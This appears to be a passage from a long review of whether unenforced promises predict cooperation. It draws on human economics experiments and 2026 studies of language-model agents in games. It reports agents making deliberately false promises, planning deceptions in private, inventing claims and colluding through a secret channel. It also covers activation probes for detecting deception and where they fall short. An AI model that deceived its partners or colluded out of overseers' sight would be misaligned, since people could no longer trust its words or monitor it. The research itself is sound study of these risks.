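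Researchers who study how artificial agents develop languages have used the same measure for years. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of that field, lists it as "speaker consistency". *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) separates speaker consistency from "positive listening", where the recipient's behaviour changes in response to the message. One can occur without the other, since Blue may react strongly to a message that carries no information about what Red will do.

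### The same channel with three kinds of sender

In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) measured how much information messages from different kinds of sender carried. All the agents ran on Gemma-3-12B, a small language model from Google. Each pairing played 15 games with messages and 15 without, and each game was a 30-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both agents got 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 point if they both defected. If only one defected, it got 5 points and its partner got 0.

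Each action had a 10% chance of flipping to its opposite, so a defection might be an accident. Agents saw which actions took effect, but not which ones their opponents had intended. An honest agent could therefore usefully explain that it had defected by accident, but a dishonest agent could claim the same after defecting on purpose.

The researchers gave each agent one of three personas through its prompt. The neutral persona had no motive beyond its own payoff. The benevolent persona cared about its opponent's payoff as much as its own and did not wish to deceive, but would defend itself against exploitation. The deceptive persona cared more about its own payoff, and its prompt allowed it to consider misleading the opponent if that served its interest.

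After the recipient had seen the current round's moves, a message from the benevolent persona added an average of 0.50 bits of information about that persona's next action. A message from the neutral persona added 0.49 bits, and one from the deceptive persona added 0.02. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, so a benevolent or neutral message removed about half that much.

The honest personas' messages were informative because they varied with what the agents were doing. In one game between two neutral agents, both defected in rounds 16 and 17. One said that it was defecting but hoped they could cooperate from then on, and both returned to cooperation in round 18. In a matching game without messages, two neutral agents retaliated against each other in different rounds and were stuck in mutual defection from round 20. Over all the games, messages raised the neutral persona's chance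 of returning to cooperation after both agents had defected, from 9% to 22%.

The deceptive persona promised cooperation almost regardless of what it did. The published percentages are easy to misread because they start from different sets of rounds:

| Figure for the deceptive persona | Starting from | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | Rounds in which it chose to defect | How often its message promised cooperation |
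| 75% | Rounds in which it chose to cooperate | How often its message promised cooperation |
| 84% | Messages that promised cooperation | How often it defected |
| 0.02 bits | Messages, given the current moves | Information about its action in the next round |

The likelihood ratio is 0.75 divided by 0.89, or about 0.84, so a promise from this persona was very slight evidence against cooperation. (The match with the 84% in the table is a coincidence.) The agents chose an action and then wrote a message, which the opponent read before the next round, so the ratio relates each message to a choice the agent had already made. For forecasting the next move, the relevant figure is the 0.02 bits, which also shows that the promises were nearly useless.

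This persona broke 84% of its promises, but the promises added little warning. The percentages together imply that it chose to cooperate in slightly less than a fifth of all rounds, and in about 16% of the rounds in which it promised to. An opponent that knew the persona would have expected defection without reading its messages.

### When empty promises pay

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can stop cooperating with a partner that exploits it. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which more successful personas become more common. When agents could send messages, the deceptive persona died out and the population usually became entirely benevolent. Without messages, an all-deceiver population resisted the other personas in 26% of the simulations.

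A public goods game gave the opposite result. In each round, each of four agents chose either to harvest apples, which they split with the other harvesters, or to clean up pollution, which earned them nothing. At least two had to clean each round to stop the pollution from growing, and too much pollution destroyed the harvest. The table shows the average payoff per round when one deceptive agent joined three others.

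| Three other agents | Channel | Deceptive agent | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | Silent | 3.76 | 2.14 |
| Benevolent | Open | 7.13 | 1.38 |
| Neutral | Silent | 3.92 | 2.03 |
| Neutral | Open | 7.87 | 1.21 |

Opening the channel roughly doubled the deceiver's payoff and left the others worse off. The deceiver pledged to clean in 43% of the rounds in which it harvested, compared with 0.3% for the benevolent persona and none for the neutral persona. The other agents could see who had harvested in earlier rounds, but they still cleaned more when the channel was open, in 71–78% of rounds compared with 62–63% without it. They could not deny apples to one harvester without giving up their own harvest. The deceiver's pledges therefore appear to have influenced the others despite being poor evidence of what it would do.

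### Looking inside the sender

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also tested whether they could detect the deceptive persona's broken promises without relying on its messages. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The probe had to distinguish promises the agent chose to break from promises it meant to keep but that the random flip broke.

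Each classifier's score is the chance that it ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe scored 1.00. A classifier that used the words of the messages scored 0.65, and one that used the words of the agent's private written reasoning scored 0.50.

This is good evidence that the activations contained the agent's choice, but weaker evidence that they contained an intention to deceive. The probe read the activations at the point where the agent declared its action, before it wrote the message. It could have succeeded just by detecting whether the agent was about to cooperate or defect. Only 25 of the 1,261 cases were promises the agent had meant to keep, so the perfect score is based on few examples of that kind. The reasoning classifier used only single words and word pairs, so a careful reader might find more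 in the same text.

Probes also perform poorly when false alarms must be rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for detecting falsification by AI agents. The probe scored 0.979 on the same kind of scale, but it caught only 57% of the runs that contained falsification when its threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and 19% when it was set to flag 1%.

The deception in Tirapongprasert and colleagues' games also came from a prompt. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), models that learned to deceive because training rewarded it are a harder case for probes than models told to deceive. The games show that the same 12-billion-parameter model, using the same channel, can send messages that are either quite informative or almost worthless. Because they tested only that model, in assigned roles, they can't show how often other agents would make empty promises on their own.

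### When Blue does not know the sender's type

Blue usually doesn't know which kind of Red it faces, so it has to average over the possibilities. Suppose that half of all Reds are honest and half are deceptive, with the following invented rates:

| Type of Red | Chance of peace before an offer | Offers if it will keep the peace | Offers if it will attack | Likelihood ratio | Chance of peace after an offer |
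|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 80% | 95% | 5% | 19 | 98.7% |
| Deceptive | 20% | 90% | 90% | 1 | 20% |
| Unknown | 50% | 94% | 73% | 1.29 | 56% |

When Blue doesn't know Red's type, Red's offer rates are averages weighted by how common each type is among future partners and among future attackers. Four fifths of the attackers are deceptive, and nearly all of those make an offer, so the overall ratio is 1.29. Averaging the two types' ratios, 19 and 1, to get 10 would be a serious mistake. The same offer should make Blue almost certain of peace if it knows Red is honest, leave its estimate at 20% if it knows Red is deceptive, and raise it only from 50% to 56% if it can't tell. In this example, an offer even makes it slightly more likely that Red is deceptive, because deceptive Reds make offers more often.

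Honesty is also different from cooperativeness. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), agents built on the model Grok cooperated in only 16% of rounds when they played without messages, but their deception rate was 0.9%. Because such an agent rarely cooperates and rarely lies, its offer could be strong evidence that it will cooperate.

Learning a sender's type in one game may not help predict what it will do in another. *When Agents Lie* (2026) found that agents built on Llama broke 88% of their commitments in a public goods game but only 10% in a game about overusing a shared resource. Agents built on a GPT model broke 26% in the public goods game and 74% in the shared resource game. Blue therefore needs a record of what this Red promised and then did under similar incentives.

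Zhang and colleagues tested the value of such a record by giving their eight predictor models a list that paired each student's earlier statements with the choices that followed. In the 53 rounds where the models had put the chance of a kept announcement at 69%, the list lowered their estimate to 40%, which matched the rate at which students kept their announcements. Showing the models the earlier conversations without the paired outcomes lowered the estimate only to 60%.

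## Why people often keep promises that nobody enforces

Psychologists have known since the late 1950s that people cooperate more in social dilemmas after they talk, even when the talk doesn't change the payoffs and nobody enforces what they agree. These experiments with people are strong evidence against the assumption behind discounting Red's offer, which is that Red will attack if it has something to gain, whatever it has promised.

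*Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) reviewed 35 years of Prisoner's Dilemma experiments and found that a model of pure self-interest usually failed to predict what people did, especially when it came to the role of language. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) pooled 45 estimates of how much communication raises cooperation and found a large average effect of 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperativeness follows a bell curve, the average person who could talk cooperated more than about 84% of the people who couldn't.

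The effect on cooperation was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion but 0.46 for written messages. An alliance offer typed into a game is much closer to a written message, so Blue should expect a smaller effect than the overall figure of 1.01. *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, a meta-analysis of 187 estimates, put the effect of rewarding cooperators at 0.51 and of punishing defectors at 0.70. Written messages therefore seem to increase cooperation nearly as much as rewards do, though the comparison is rough because the two meta-analyses cover different experiments.

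Part of the advantage of meeting in person has little to do with promises. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) found that face-to-face communication raised cooperation by 56 percentage points. It attributes roughly 74% of that increase, or about 41 points, to people working out how cooperative their partner was and acting accordingly. That leaves about 15 points for promises and feeling closer to the partner. People can do this even though they are poor at telling lies from truths, perhaps because it is easier to judge what a person is generally like than whether one statement is true.

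### Talk, fines and both together

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) compared talk with punishment in *Covenants with and without a Sword*. The title alludes to Hobbes's claim that covenants without the sword are only words. Groups of eight people repeatedly divided tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource that paid less per token as the group put more into it. The group would earn most by putting 36 tokens into the shared resource, but in equilibrium it would put in 64.

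*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom 1998) reports that when each person had 10 tokens per round and nobody could talk, groups earned 37% of the maximum. When they could meet before every round, they earned close to 100%, and people broke their agreements on only 19 of 368 occasions, or 5%. They made their choices in private and afterwards learned only the group's total. They could therefore tell that someone had cheated but not who, and all they could do was scold the unknown cheat, with remarks such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon".

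When each player had 25 tokens, a single cheat could take far more. The researchers tested fines only in this version, where a player could pay 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents.

| 25-token groups | Share of maximum earned | Rate of broken agreements |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | −3% | No agreements |
| Talk before every round | 62% | 13% |
| Fines only | 39%, but fees and fines wiped out the gain | No agreements |
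| One talk, then fines | 85%, or 69% after fees and fines | Not given |
| Groups that agreed on their own fines | 93% | 4% |
| Groups that could have done so but didn't | 56% | 42% |

Groups that could only talk did better than groups that could only fine each other. People used the fines too often, and some retaliated against those they suspected of fining them. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports the same result from a later experiment by a team that included Ostrom, in which players' avatars gathered tokens on a screen.

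The last two rows are weaker evidence than they look, because only six groups took part and they chose whether to adopt fines. The two groups that didn't may have contained less cooperative people, which would also explain why they broke so many agreements.

Ostrom (2000), in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*, reports that face-to-face talk sustains cooperation even in the final round. By comparison, over 70% of players in repeated public goods games typically contribute nothing in a round they know is the last. This suggests that these groups did not keep their word only to protect later rounds.

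### Guilt, or a dislike of breaking one's word

Economists have two main explanations for why people keep promises that nobody enforces. One is that people feel guilty when they let others down, and a promise matters because it raises the other person's expectations. The other is that people dislike breaking their word, whatever anyone expects.

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, proposed the first explanation and tested it with a game that two strangers played once. Player A could stay out, which gave each player $5, or trust player B. If A trusted B, B could either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave A $12 five times in six and nothing otherwise. A player A who got nothing therefore couldn't be certain that B had been selfish.

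In their model, B's guilt from not rolling is proportional to the amount B thinks A expected to receive. If B thinks A puts the chance of a roll at *τ*, then A expects $10*τ* on average, and B's guilt is worth $10*γτ*, where *γ* is B's sensitivity to guilt. B gets $14 by not rolling and $10 by rolling, so B rolls if 14 − 10*γτ* is less than 10, which means that *γτ* must exceed 0.4. If B thinks A expects a roll with 50% probability, B rolls only if *γ* is above 0.8. A promise that raises this probability to 80% lowers the threshold to 0.5, so B has more reason to keep a promise if B thinks A believes it.

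When B could send A a written message, the share of Bs who rolled rose from 44% to 67%. Messages from A to B didn't help (39% rolled), so it seems to matter that the message comes from the person who faces the temptation. As the model predicts, Bs who rolled thought that A had expected more of them. But a B who plans to roll may just assume that A expects it, which would also explain this pattern.

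Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, separated the two accounts with an experiment. Pairs of students exchanged short messages before they knew which of them would decide, and most promised to roll. The computer then picked one student in each pair as the decider. In half the pairs, it also replaced the other student with someone from a different pair. Only the decider knew about the switch, and the decider could read what the newcomer's previous partner had promised.

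A new partner who had received a promise from someone else expected about as much as the original partner did, and the deciders knew this. If people kept promises only because they would feel guilty about disappointing expectations, deciders would have treated both partners alike. The table shows how often they rolled.

| | Same partner | New partner, promised a roll by someone else | New partner, promised nothing |
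|---|---|---|---|
| **Decider had promised to roll** | 73% | 54% | 52% |
| **Decider had not promised** | 52% | 54% | 56% |

Deciders kept their own promises much more often than they honoured other people's. When deciders faced a newcomer, someone else's promise to that newcomer made no significant difference to what they did, although they correctly thought that newcomers with promises expected more. This is good evidence that people care about keeping their word for its own sake. It doesn't rule out guilt as an additional motive, and economists still disagree about how much guilt contributes.

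In the table, students who had promised were no kinder to newcomers than students who hadn't, so promises don't seem to go with cooperation only because nicer people make them. The promise seems to have created an obligation to one particular person.

Fear of the experimenter's opinion doesn't seem to explain why people keep unenforced promises. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a replication of Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment under a double-blind procedure designed to remove that concern. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

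### A promise can change behaviour and still be weak evidence

Red's promise might make Red more likely to keep the peace while giving Blue very little evidence that Red will. Among deciders in Vanberg's experiment who kept their original partners, a promise came before 85% of the decisions to roll and 69% of the decisions not to. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.2 because four deciders in five made a promise, so hearing one would raise the estimated chance of a roll from 69% to 73%. Yet comparison with deciders whose partners were switched shows that having made the promise to their current partner raised the chance of a roll by about 19 points.

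In Charness and Dufwenberg's games, only about half of the Bs promised to roll, which was the cooperative choice. Of those who promised, 79% rolled, compared with 33% of the rest. Seeing a promise therefore raises the estimated chance of a roll from 57% to 79%, a likelihood ratio of about 2.9. Bs could also write nothing, or write a message that committed them to nothing, and many of the selfish ones did.

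If Red hasn't promised anything, Blue may therefore benefit from asking for a promise. Making one could change what Red does, even if Blue learns little from hearing it.

### Large stakes and slippery wording

Students playing for a few dollars may not tell us much about serious temptations. Burton-Chellew and West therefore studied the British television show *Golden Balls* in *Correlates of cooperation in a one-shot high-stakes televised prisoners' dilemma*. The show's contestants were more varied and often played for far larger sums. At the end of each episode, two contestants talk in front of the audience and then secretly choose to split or steal the jackpot. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that contestant takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Stealing therefore never pays less than splitting, whatever the other contestant does.

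Van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012), in *Split or Steal?*, studied the game show *Golden Balls*, where the jackpots averaged over $20,000. Contestants cooperated surprisingly often when the jackpot was large by everyday standards but tiny for the show. In a similar American programme, *Friend or Foe*, almost half the contestants cooperated, and *Social Learning and Coordination in High-Stakes Games* (2003) found no change as the stakes rose from $200 to more than $10,000. Small stakes alone therefore don't explain cooperation in the laboratory. However, these cooperation rates don't isolate the effect of promises, and contestants on television also have a public reputation to think about.

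The wording of contestants' statements before they chose helped predict whether they would cooperate. Turmunkh and colleagues (2019), in *Malleable Lies*, reasoned that defectors who dislike lying would prefer statements they could later defend as true. They classified statements as explicit or implicit, and as conditional or unconditional. To use invented examples, "I will split" is explicit and unconditional, "I'll split if you will" adds a condition, and "I've always been a fair person" only implies a choice. Contestants who made conditional or implicit statements were less likely to cooperate.

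"I won't attack you before turn nine" should reassure Blue more than "I'd hate to see us fight". If Red sends the second message, Blue can ask for the first and see whether Red avoids giving it. This test would work less well if Red knew about it and didn't mind lying outright.

### What a dislike of lying does to the incentives

If lying bothers Red, breaking a promise makes it feel worse, even though the rules of the game attach no penalty to its messages. Only a Red that breaks its promise feels this discomfort, so the promise is a mild costly signal.

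In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, attacking earns Red 1 more than keeping the peace. Suppose that breaking a promise causes Red discomfort that lowers its payoff by *c*. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the chance that Blue keeps the peace raises Red's expected payoff by 0.2, so Red's best choice depends on how much Blue trusts promises.

| A promise raises Blue's chance of peace by | Red's best choice if *c* is low | Red's best choice if *c* is high |
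|---|---|---|
| 30 points (worth 0.6) | *c* below 0.6: promise, then attack | *c* above 0.6: attack without promising |
| 60 points (worth 1.2) | *c* below 1: promise, then attack | *c* above 1: promise and keep the peace |

When promises sway Blue only slightly, some attackers stay silent because they strongly dislike lying, which makes an offer better evidence of peace. The same dislike leads some would-be attackers to cooperate when promises sway Blue a lot, because they want Blue's trust enough to make a promise and keep it.

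The second effect requires Red to speak before it makes its final choice, as Farrell pointed out in reply to Aumann's argument about the stag hunt. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, Charness (2000) tested Aumann's conjecture in the laboratory by varying whether senders wrote their messages before or after choosing their moves. Messages led to the efficient outcome more often when they came first, which supports Farrell's point. Clark and colleagues had found a much smaller effect in their version of the game, so how much such a promise helps depends on the set-up.

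People's reluctance to lie is also limited. In Ostrom's groups, the rate of broken agreements rose from 5% to 13% when each player had more tokens to cheat with. Several other conditions probably weaken this reluctance too.

People seem less likely to keep a promise when they are distant from the person they made it to. Ostrom reports that promises sent through computer terminals produce much less cooperation than face-to-face talk, and she suggests that hearing and seeing angry people is a further deterrent to breaking a promise. Anonymity may therefore matter more when it hides Red from Blue than when it hides Red from the experimenter. In Vanberg's experiment, the obligation to keep a promise didn't extend to newcomers, so Blue also shouldn't count on a pact if someone else takes over Red's side halfway through the game.

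Vague wording makes a promise easier to break because Red can betray Blue without quite lying. In some games, even a plain lie may not bother the person telling it. Charness and Dufwenberg give the example of poker, where nobody expects the truth and so nobody feels guilty about deceiving anyone. Many Diplomacy players may see their promises the same way. The two explanations of promise-keeping could have different implications here. If Blue openly says that it doesn't believe Red, Red should feel less guilt about disappointing Blue, but it may still dislike breaking its word.

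All of this evidence comes from people. Ostrom argues that people have evolved a propensity to learn social norms, and that they feel guilt when they break one and shame when others find out. The payoffs of a game don't guarantee that another kind of agent feels either. A language model agent has learned from a lot of human writing about promises, and its training may have rewarded honesty, so it could well keep its word. But it could also have learned how people phrase a sincere promise without acquiring their reluctance to break one. We therefore can't use the 73% of students who kept their promises to the same partner as a substitute for measuring the agent itself.

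## Whether AI agents keep promises that nobody enforces

Several experiments in 2026 tested whether language model agents do what they said they would do. In some, the agents didn't carry out most of the plans they had announced. In others, agents that could talk cooperated more than those that couldn't, and one pair seems to have honoured a secret pact for dozens of games. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the experiments differ in who wrote the promise, what a player gained by breaking it and how long the players kept playing together.

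### Announcements that the models did not write

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They prompted each model with the rules of a game, what it had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced. They told it to maximise its own payout and asked what it would actually do. Each game lasted one round, so breaking an announcement couldn't damage a model's reputation.

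The six games had three to five players. Three of the games gave players two options. In one, they chose whether to volunteer for an unpleasant task. In another, they ordered a cheap or an expensive dish when the table splits the bill. In the third, they stayed at home or went to a bar that is only fun when it is less than half full. In the other three games, players chose a number from 0 to 5 for how many fish to take from a shared lake, how many tokens to put into a common pool, or how much effort to put into a joint project. The researchers asked each model about each scenario five times and used its most common answer.

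On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate, at 68.2%, and the small Qwen3-30B had by far the lowest, at 29.4%. The number of players made almost no difference.

Every possible announcement was paired with every situation, so a player that ignored its own announcement would depart from it half the time in the two-option games and five times in six in the others. That averages 66.7% across the games, which is exactly GPT-5-mini's rate. GPT-5-mini also scored 50% in nearly all the two-option games and 83% in the others, so its announcements seem to have had no influence on what it did. The models' average of 56.6% is only ten points lower, which suggests that announcements had little influence on most of them.

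A high rate can also come from a model consistently doing the opposite of what it announces. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in every bar scenario with three or four players, even though half of these changes left it worse off. Anyone who knew this could have predicted its choice perfectly from the announcement.

### Who gains when an agent breaks its word

Shi and colleagues sorted departures from announced actions by their effect on the player and on the group, assuming everyone else acted as they had announced. In the table, Red is the player who departs. The shares of all scenarios are averages calculated from the published results for each model.

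| Kind | Effect on Red | Effect on the group | Example | Share of all scenarios | Rate when possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Gains | No worse off | Red cuts its effort to match the least active partner | 29% | 73% |
| Selfish | Gains | Worse off | Red keeps tokens it had announced for the pool | 16% | 38% |
| Altruistic | No gain, or a loss | Better off | Red orders the cheap dish after announcing the expensive one | 3% | 28% |
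| Sabotaging | No gain, or a loss | No better off | Red is the only volunteer and backs out | 9% | 19% |

A win-win departure is hardly a betrayal, as the joint project shows. Each player earns $3 times the lowest effort in the group, minus $2 times its own effort. Suppose Red has announced an effort of 5 and the lowest announcement among the others is 2. If Red keeps its word, it gets 3 × 2 − 2 × 5, or −$4. If it lowers its effort to 2, it gets $2. The others earn the same either way, so they have no reason to complain, although the term "win-win" implies that they gain.

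The common pool is closer to an alliance offer. With three players, each token Red contributes grows to 1.5 tokens, which all three share equally. If Red withholds a token it had announced, it gains half a token and each of the others loses half a token. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-235B announced a contribution in 83% of these scenarios and gave less than they had announced every time. Qwen3-30B always gave exactly what it had announced.

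About half of all departures were therefore harmless adjustments, and a little over a quarter were selfish. For Blue, the 38% is more relevant than the headline figure of 56.6%, because a Red that attacks a trusting neighbour gains at the neighbour's expense. Some departures in the sabotaging category may also have been failed gambles. An agent that said it would volunteer and then refuses may be betting that someone else will step in.

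Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 read the reasoning behind 20,428 departures and rate how aware each model seemed of breaking its word. The scale ran from not mentioning the announcement to reasoning strategically about the choice being hidden. For most models, most departures scored near the bottom. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly optimising their payoffs without reflection, rather than setting out to deceive. That is plausible, but the prompt asked for only brief reasoning, and a model may take account of something it doesn't write down.

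### Would the models break promises of their own?

The main limitation of this experiment is that the researchers assigned the announcements. They did so to give every model the same opportunities, and they argue that models that break assigned commitments would probably break their own too.

This argument is weak. A model that writes its own announcement can announce what it already plans to do, so many of the harmless mismatches would never arise. Authorship also matters to people. The students in Vanberg's experiment kept their own promises much more often than they honoured other people's, so an observer who had seen only how they treated other people's promises would have wrongly concluded that promises didn't influence them.

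A model could also be less honest when it writes its own announcements. An agent that wants others to contribute to the common pool has a reason to announce a large contribution and then give nothing, whereas an assigned announcement involves no such plan. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether models keep their own promises more or less often than assigned ones.

*When Agents Lie*, by largely the same team, let the agents make their own announcements. Three models played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, an agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. The same model could break none of its announcements in one game and nearly all of them in another, so the prediction about self-made promises was right for some games and wrong for others.

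Agents that broke their word had usually planned to. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90% of the departures were already in the private plan, and the figure was at least 96% for GPT-5.2 and Llama-4-Maverick in the restaurant and bar games. These departures were lies about what the agent intended rather than changes of mind, and they look very different from the unreflective ones in the one-round games. *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), a master's thesis that brings the experiments together, links the difference to the structure of the interaction. Asking for a plan may also contribute, since it gives an agent somewhere to write down a deception and may suggest that the plan and the announcement can differ.

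The researchers also mixed different models in one group. Some treated announcements as binding and others treated them as cheap talk, and this mismatch led to payoff gaps of up to 5.00 points. The models that relied on others' announcements presumably earned less. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. Letting the model in the minority speak last, after hearing the others, didn't narrow them.

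### Deception without a request for announcements

An agent that has to announce something every round cannot keep quiet about its plans. Shi, Zhang and colleagues, in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, therefore tested whether the deception came from the agents or from how researchers had set up the games. In their simulated settlement, GPT-5.4 agents gathered resources, pursued goals described in a story and wrote whatever messages they liked. The prompts didn't mention deception or strategy.

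The agents still deceived one another, and surprisingly, they did so most often when their goals were fully aligned. Deception appeared in 28.65% of messages in that case, compared with 21.65% when the agents were competing and 19.31% when they shared only some goals. Invented claims were two to seven times as common in the late rounds as in the early ones, as the settlement's supplies ran down.

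Competing agents deceived differently, by talking less and hoarding resources. Among them, rounds with planned deception outnumbered rounds with impulsive deception by about four to one, while the ratio was roughly reversed among aligned agents. In 61–93% of the rounds with planned deception, the agents sent no deceptive message because they planned to withhold something instead.

The set-up therefore doesn't cause all of the deception, but it affects its form. An agent that would have stayed silent may make a false promise if the rules demand a statement. So for Blue, a promise Red volunteers may be better evidence than one the game requires, and Red's silence may be a warning. The students in Zhang and colleagues' games also defected more often when they had said nothing about their choice.

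These percentages are not rates of broken promises. Shi's thesis lists a log of the agents' discoveries as the standard of truth, so the deceptive messages seem to have been mainly about facts. The experiment also used only one model and changed the whole setting along with the protocol, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from the freedom to stay silent.

### Talk and steadier play

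*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* reports a much more favourable effect of talk. Four small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, played 19,200 repeated games of ten rounds each. The games included the Prisoner's Dilemma, the stag hunt and Harmony, in which cooperation is best whatever the other player does. In half of the 19,200 games, each agent sent one sentence before every round, and both agents saw both messages before acting.

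Agents switched between their two actions at 63.8% of opportunities without messages and 18.9% with them. Messages made play significantly steadier in 71 of 96 combinations of model, game and story, and less steady in five. In all five, the story presented the game as a social or team situation.

Steadiness alone doesn't show cooperation, since an agent that always attacks is perfectly steady. But the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated also rose, by 26 to 30 percentage points depending on the game, including in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

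Some of the improvement came from correcting odd behaviour in two models. Without messages, Qwen alternated between cooperating and defecting every round in 91.5% of its runs, and Granite did much the same. They did this even in Harmony, where defecting can only hurt the player who does it. Talk reduced switching by 83 percentage points for Qwen and 74 for Granite, but by only 15 for Gemma and 8 for Falcon. The experiment didn't compare each message with the action that followed, so it shows that talk can support cooperation among small models, but not how often they kept their word.

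### Fewer wars, but not because of the messages received

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) put two agents in a situation much like Red and Blue's. In each period, both agents chose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The prompt ranked the outcomes as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the agents didn't know that the game would stop after ten periods.

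Without messages, 65% of the 80 games ended in war. When the agents could post public messages, 42.5% of another 80 did. The published figures imply large differences between models:

| Model | Games ending in war, no messages | Games ending in war, with messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 0% |

Chupilkin attributes the decline to reassurance and trust-building, and the agents' messages are full of both, but the timing of the wars makes this explanation doubtful. Agents could read a message only in the period after it was written, and 33 of the 34 wars in games with messages began in the first period, before any message had been read. After a peaceful first period, peace was almost as stable without messages as with them, since war broke out in only 1 of 29 games without messages and 1 of 47 games with them.

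The channel's effect was on the opening move, which agents chose before receiving any information through it. They may have been more willing to start peacefully because they expected to be able to talk later. Writing a friendly message could also have committed them to acting on it, although the answer format listed the action before the message.

Talk also protected peaceful players less than the overall decline suggests. Wars in which both sides attacked fell from 27 to 7, but one-sided attacks went from 25 to 27. These counts imply that 31% of the agents that never attacked were themselves attacked in games without messages, compared with 23% in games with messages. A peaceful Blue would have been somewhat safer with messages but would still have faced a substantial risk of attack.

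The experiment doesn't measure how often attackers make false offers, because attackers in these games had nothing to gain from making one. A message written in the period of the attack arrived too late to lower anyone's guard. Some attackers were open about their plans, and nearly half of GPT-5's messages argued for attacking or announced an attack. On a map where Blue reads the offer before moving its troops, Red has a much stronger reason to lie.

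### Agents that keep trusting a liar

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) studies how agents respond when someone else breaks a promise, using a stag hunt with four players and five rounds. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10 points. Anyone who hunts a hare gets 3, and anyone who hunts the stag without the full group gets nothing. Before each round, every player broadcasts a single word.

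Promises in this game are easy to keep, because a player who expects the others to hunt the stag loses 7 points by hunting a hare instead. El Mir and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the one-word messages raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%. In their own games without a liar, agents chose the stag 98% of the time in the first round and 85% in the last.

The researchers then replaced one agent with a program that always broadcast "stag" and always hunted hare. The other agents chose stag 98% of the time in the first round. This fell to 43% in the second, after they had seen the lie, but it was still 38% in the fifth.

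The average combines two kinds of model. Mixtral and DeepSeek, which the researchers call defection-prone, usually stopped hunting the stag for good after the first betrayal. Qwen and Llama, which they call cooperation-persistent, usually went back to it. With the liar in the group, hunting a hare always earns 3 points and hunting the stag always earns none. The defection-prone models averaged 2.42 points per round and the persistent ones 0.45, so they hunted hares in about 81% and 15% of rounds, respectively.

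The labels give the persistent models too much moral credit. Once one player is certain to hunt a hare, the stag hunt has failed. The others then help nobody by continuing to hunt the stag, and they can switch to hares without betraying anyone. In one fifth-round explanation, Qwen noted that a player had repeatedly hunted hares, but it took the group's cooperative words as a possible sign of growing trust. This looks like a mistake in weighing evidence, similar to the one Zhang and colleagues found when models predicted the students' choices.

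When the program broke its word only half the time, the others still trusted it enough to choose the stag in 61% of rounds. The program earned 2.64 points per round and they earned 2.37. If it had always kept its word, all four players would have earned 10, which is more than the program earned with either kind of lying.

The division between the two kinds of model isn't entirely fixed. GPT-4o permanently gave up on the stag in all 27 of its trials in groups of four, but in only 10 of 27 in groups of five and six. A player's response to betrayal may therefore depend on who else is in the game.

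### A secret pact that two agents seem to have kept

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) provides the clearest example of AI agents taking unenforced promises seriously. In the study, four agents played Liar's Bar, a bluffing card game. A player lays cards face down and claims that they match a target card. Only the next player may challenge the claim. If the claim was a bluff, the bluffer pulls the trigger of an imaginary revolver loaded with one bullet. If it was true, the challenger does. The last player left wins.

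From game 20 of a 50-game series, two of the agents, one running on Mistral-7B and the other on Llama-3-8B, both small models, could send each other secret messages. No prompt for this channel asked them to promise anything, but a search for set phrases found a pact not to challenge the partner in about 74% of their 1,869 messages. One agent wrote, "I won't challenge your next bluff if you decide to play one."

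The pair's challenge rate fell from 0.976 to 0.307. Their average score per game rose from 10.33 to 31.80, while the other two players' scores barely changed. In matching series without a secret channel, the same two agents' challenge rate stayed at 0.96.

Each time an agent held back from challenging its partner, it gave up the chance to earn 2 points by catching a bluff. But the pact protected both partners from the revolver, and they expected to meet again in the next game. If one had started to challenge, the other could have done the same. The pact was cheap talk under the rules, but keeping it may well have been in both agents' interests.

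The evidence that they kept their promise is good but indirect, because the challenge rate covers every claim the pair could challenge, including claims by outsiders. While all four players are alive, at most one partner sits directly after the other, so perfect loyalty would lower the combined rate only to about half. The fall to 0.307 must also reflect later stages with fewer players, or a general reluctance to challenge anyone. Agents that instead received a secret hint to spare their partner and challenge the others had a rate of 0.495.

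### Why the results differ

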